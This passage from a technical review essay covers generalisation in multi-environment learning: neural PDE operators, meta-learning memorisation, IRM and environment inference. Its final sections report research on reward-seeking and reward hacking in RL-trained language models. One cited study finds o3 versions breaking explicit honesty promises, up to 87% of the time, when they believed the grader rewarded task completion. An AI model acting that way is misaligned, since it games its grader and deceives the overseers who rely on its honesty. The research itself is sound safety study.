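PDE-JEPA generalised best, apparently in large part because it responds to each parameter separately and linearly. Without that structure, the same model had errors of 0.143 in range and 0.321 out of range, so the structure helped most when the model had to extrapolate. However, the model also had the advantage of receiving the true parameters.

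Adapting for longer may not help either. In *Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting*, Serrano, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on pure advection with speeds up to 1 and on pure diffusion with coefficients up to 1. They then tested on combinations of the two processes, and on each process alone with speeds or coefficients from 1 to 3. The table compares their method with GEPS after different numbers of gradient steps.

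| Method | Both processes, in range | Faster advection | Stronger diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPS, 100 steps | 0.265 | 1.129 | 0.599 |
| GEPS, 500 steps | 0.103 | 0.847 | 0.268 |
| GEPS, 2,000 steps | 0.034 | Diverged | Diverged |
| Operator search | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.002 |

Operator search keeps the trained weights fixed and recombines laws of motion from training. It uses an earlier model, DISCO, which takes a trajectory and outputs the weights of a small network that describes how the system moves. Applying DISCO to the training data gives a dictionary of these small networks. For a new trajectory, the search finds the four networks that best fit the observed states, tries adding another network to each, and repeats with the best four combinations. It stops when the fit no longer improves much, or when the combination has five networks. To forecast, it applies the chosen networks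 one after another within each time step. Three networks with speeds of 1, 1 and 0.5 can therefore reproduce a speed of 2.5 that never occurred in training.

This works when the new dynamics are a sum of familiar ones. Serrano and colleagues tested that limit by adding a nonlinear term that no network in the dictionary could represent. Without the term, the search had an error of 0.055, compared with 0.319 for DISCO alone. At full strength, the term nearly erased this advantage, with errors of 0.797 and 0.817 respectively. The search still estimated the advection speed correctly, but it put the diffusion coefficient at 0.048 instead of 0.3 because the fitted diffusion compensated for the missing term. The search also took 21 to 26 seconds per trajectory, and they expect computation to become a problem in three dimensions. They did not test damped waves.

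### Examples that change nothing

Extra examples can also fail to help models that adapt to a new problem using solved examples in their input. In *Generalization Limits of In-Context Operator Networks for Higher-Order Partial Differential Equations*, Mahowald (2026) trained a transformer on 19 types of problem, most of them differential equations. The network receives several solved examples of an equation and then solves a new case. Its errors were about ten times as large on unfamiliar kinds of problem as on familiar ones. On the heat equation, which was absent from training, the error stayed about the same however many examples the network received, and its solutions were too close to the average.

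Mahowald concludes that the network relied more on what it had learned in training than on the examples. This is plausible, but the test's settings could also explain the flat error. The diffusion coefficient was at most 0.01 and the forecast covered 0.1 units of time, so heat would spread over less than 5% of a rod of length 1. The answer therefore barely depends on the coefficient, and the network had little to learn from the examples. The error on some familiar problems, including the Poisson equation, didn't fall with more examples either. Giving the network examples from a different equation, as Li and colleagues did in their test with wrong demonstrations, would help show whether it was using the examples.

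A meta-learner can learn to ignore its examples if something in the input identifies the environment. Suppose each environment in the toy problem has its own instrument, and every input includes that instrument's serial number. With enough data, a network can memorise the slope for each serial number. Its expected error in the training environments is then 0.25, even without an adaptation set. A network that ignores the serial number and makes the best use of one labelled example has an expected error of 0.45, so training favours memorisation. In a new environment, the memorising network might use the slope it learned for the most similar serial number. That slope is independent of the new one, so the expected error is 2.25, which is worse than the 1.25 from pooled training.

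Mingzhang Yin and colleagues described this problem in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2020). Image benchmarks usually avoid it by renumbering the classes in each task. For other kinds of data, Yin and colleagues penalise the amount of information the shared weights store about the training tasks, which encourages the network to get that information from the examples instead. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on few tasks also memorised those tasks, but they used the examples to infer which one was most likely.

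Swapping in wrong examples would expose a network that ignores them, but preventing the problem by altering the training labels takes some care. Multiplying all the labels in each training sequence by a random +1 or −1 would force the network to use the examples to find the sign of the slope, but it could still look up the size from the serial number. Adding a random slope to each sequence would work better, because adding a slope to a line produces another plausible line. If the added slopes had a variance of 9, the excess error after one example in a new environment would be about 0.24, close to the best possible 0.20. For X-rays, the obvious equivalent is to swap "healthy" and "ill" at random, but this would also prevent the network from learning in advance what illness looks like.

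### Hidden parameters that the examples do not reveal

Sometimes the model uses the adaptation set correctly and still learns nothing from it. In the toy problem, suppose every example from the new environment has x = 0. The labels are then only noise, y = ε, whatever the slope. Even after a thousand such examples, the best estimate of the slope is still 2, and the expected error at x = 1 or x = −1 is still 1.25.

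Inputs close to zero reveal the slope very slowly. With normally distributed slopes and noise, the remaining variance of the slope after n examples is

1 / (1 + Σᵢ xᵢ²/0.25).

One example at x = 1 reduces the variance from 1 to 0.2. At x = 0.1, it takes 100 examples to do the same.

Predator and prey populations are a more realistic example. Data from an ecosystem at equilibrium determine the ratios γ/δ and α/β, but not the individual rates α, β, γ and δ. Doubling all four rates would leave the data unchanged, but the populations would cycle twice as fast after a disturbance. A model fitted to these data could therefore match every observation and still be badly wrong about when the next crash will happen.

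A model can have a low error on the adaptation set even when the examples don't determine the context. A better check is how sharply the adaptation loss rises when the context changes, which the matrix VᵀHₑV measures in CoDA's formula for the context. If this matrix is close to zero in some direction, the examples give almost no information about that part of the context, and the penalty determines it instead. The penalty limits the error by keeping the model near the average environment, but it doesn't supply the missing information.

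The remedy is to collect examples that depend more strongly on the hidden parameter, such as a recording of the ecosystem after a disturbance. A robot can often do this by trying a different push, but a hospital usually can't change its patients for the sake of a model, and disturbing an ecosystem may do harm. However, the unknown parameter may not matter if the model will only receive inputs like those in the adaptation set, just as the slope doesn't affect the prediction at x = 0.

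### Missing and mistaken labels

Wrong environment labels can hide the differences that multi-environment training depends on. In the earlier example, one hospital had precise urgency scores and the other had noisy ones. With correct labels and a strong penalty, IRM dropped the score and had an error of 1.00 in a hospital where the scale was reversed. Shuffling the hospital labels would give both groups the same mixture of patients. IRM's penalty would then be zero at the pooled solution, so IRM would return that solution, which has an error of 4.22 in the hospital with the reversed scale.

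When labels are missing, DynaInfer, the method that Liu and colleagues use to guess them, alternates between assigning trajectories and refitting models. In CoDA's notation, with Lᵢ as the loss on trajectory i, the assignment step is:

eᵢ = the e that minimises Lᵢ(w₀ + Vcₑ).

The refitting step keeps those assignments fixed:

minimise Σᵢ Lᵢ(w₀ + Vc_eᵢ) + penalty over w₀, V and all the contexts.

If each refit finds the minimum, neither step can increase the total loss. Liu and colleagues compare the procedure to k-means clustering, with a fitted model in place of each cluster's centre.

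Like k-means, the procedure can get stuck at a poor solution. Suppose the toy problem has no noise and its true slopes are 1 and 3. If the starting guesses are 1.5 and 2.2, the procedure assigns each group to a different guess, and the first refit gives 1 and 3. If the starting guesses are 0 and −1, it assigns every trajectory to 0, which is closer to both slopes. The refit then moves that guess to 2 and leaves the other at −1 with no data. All the trajectories stay assigned to 2, which is the pooled solution.

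The table gives mean squared errors in new environments for CoDA with the sparse penalty, trained with different labels. The new environments always had correct labels.

| Labels in training | Predators and prey (×10⁻⁵) | Gray–Scott (×10⁻⁴) | Fluid flow (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trajectories in one group | 4,010 | 28.5 | 12.5 |
| Random groups | 114 | 29.2 | 46.6 |
| Each trajectory its own group | 172 | 10.8 | 20.4 |
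| Inferred by DynaInfer | 8.37 | 2.41 | 9.27 |
| True labels | 5.85 | 2.66 | 7.46 |

DynaInfer came close to the true labels on all three systems and beat the other substitutes. Its small advantage over the true labels on Gray–Scott is well within the variation between runs. On new trajectories from the predator–prey training ecosystems, however, its error over five runs was 18 ± 34 (×10⁻⁵), compared with 3.2 ± 0.2 for the true labels. The spread is larger than the average, which suggests that at least one run had a much larger error than the others and may have got stuck.

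To use DynaInfer, the user must also know which observations belong to the same trajectory. With isolated examples, as in the toy design with 1,000 environments and one example from each, the method could not distinguish a different slope from noise. The user must also choose the number of groups. Liu and colleagues found that choosing too few increased the error, while choosing too many did little harm, so overestimating seems safer.

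Another approach is to create environments instead of recovering them. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) starts with a family of transformations, such as recolouring or rotating images. The method learns which transformations to apply, and how often, while training the predictor. On Colored MNIST, this raised IRM's accuracy on the usual test from 66.8% to 72.3%, about the same as IRM achieved with two better-chosen environments (72.2%).

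In the learned environments, colour disagreed with the label about 35% of the time on average and shape 25%, so even pooled training would have had less reason to follow colour. Running pooled training on the same environments would show how much IRM's penalty contributed. The objective also minimises the loss over the choice of environments, so it favours easy ones. A second penalty counteracts this by keeping the choice close to a fixed starting distribution. When Matymov and colleagues removed it, colour's average disagreement with the label fell to 20% and accuracy fell to 67.5%.

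A larger gain, from 65.8% to 94.2% on rotated digits, is weak evidence of generalisation to unseen environments, because the standard IRM model trained on two angles while the learned distribution covered all five test angles. On Waterbirds, the method raised group DRO's accuracy on the worst-performing group from 86.0% to 87.8% with a large network, and left it at 78.0% with a smaller one. The method also depends on someone choosing a family of transformations that includes the relevant change, and doing that for a shortcut requires already knowing a good deal about it.

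### Strategies that work in every environment

Training in varied environments weakens a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in some of them. In a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to play CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. It learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. More levels of the same kind would not have corrected this, because running right would have worked in those too. Moving the coin in some training levels would make the two strategies produce different results.

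This remedy may not work for reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader (the process that scores its answers in training) will reward, and does that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through actions its designers didn't intend. A model might consider cheating on a programming test, decide that the grader would probably detect it, and solve the problem properly. This model is seeking reward without hacking, and it gives the same answer as a model that simply did the task. Wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two models can't be distinguished using the training data, just as a slope can't be determined from examples at x = 0.

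A simple calculation shows why variety might favour such a general strategy. Suppose the general strategy starts out 100 times less common than each environment's specialised trick, and that both earn full reward. Each training update multiplies the weight of any strategy that succeeds by 1.1. If all 100 updates come from one environment, the trick and the general strategy grow equally, so the trick remains 100 times more common. With 50 updates from each of two environments, each trick grows for only 50 updates while the general strategy grows for all 100 and ends up slightly more common than either trick. If the 100 updates are split evenly across ten environments, the general strategy ends up about 53 times more common than any trick. The same arithmetic applies to a general strategy that the developer wants, such as understanding the task and doing it as intended, so variety favours both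 general strategies over specialised tricks but doesn't favour the intended one over the other.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, may offer a way to test such arguments. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

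A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this in language models using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / E[w],

where z is the trait and w is how strongly training reinforces an output. If 10% of outputs have the trait and training reinforces them 1.5 times as strongly as the rest, for whatever reason, the share rises to about 14% after one round. Varied environments can cancel this effect if the correlation between trait and reward changes sign between them, but not if it is the same everywhere.

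So far, researchers have measured the effect of more training, but not of more varied training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They further trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

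| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Since the two copies differed only in the documents, this is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affected the later model's behaviour. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during the run, while preferences between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed much less. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with an existing version trained to cheat on tests. On average, the original shifted 33 points towards the grader's preferences and the version trained to cheat shifted 86.

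These results may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the main finding with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Differences in the models, their training or the details of the test could explain the different results. Neither study compares narrow and varied training with equal computation, so neither tests the prediction about variety. A direct test would train one copy of a model on a few environments and another on many, with the same number of updates, and then apply the contrastive documents to both.

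Adding environments is a poor remedy for a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model will also score well in any new environments meant to expose it, so training has nothing to penalise. Another option is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, so that the behaviour conflicts less with its instructions. They describe this as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalisation.
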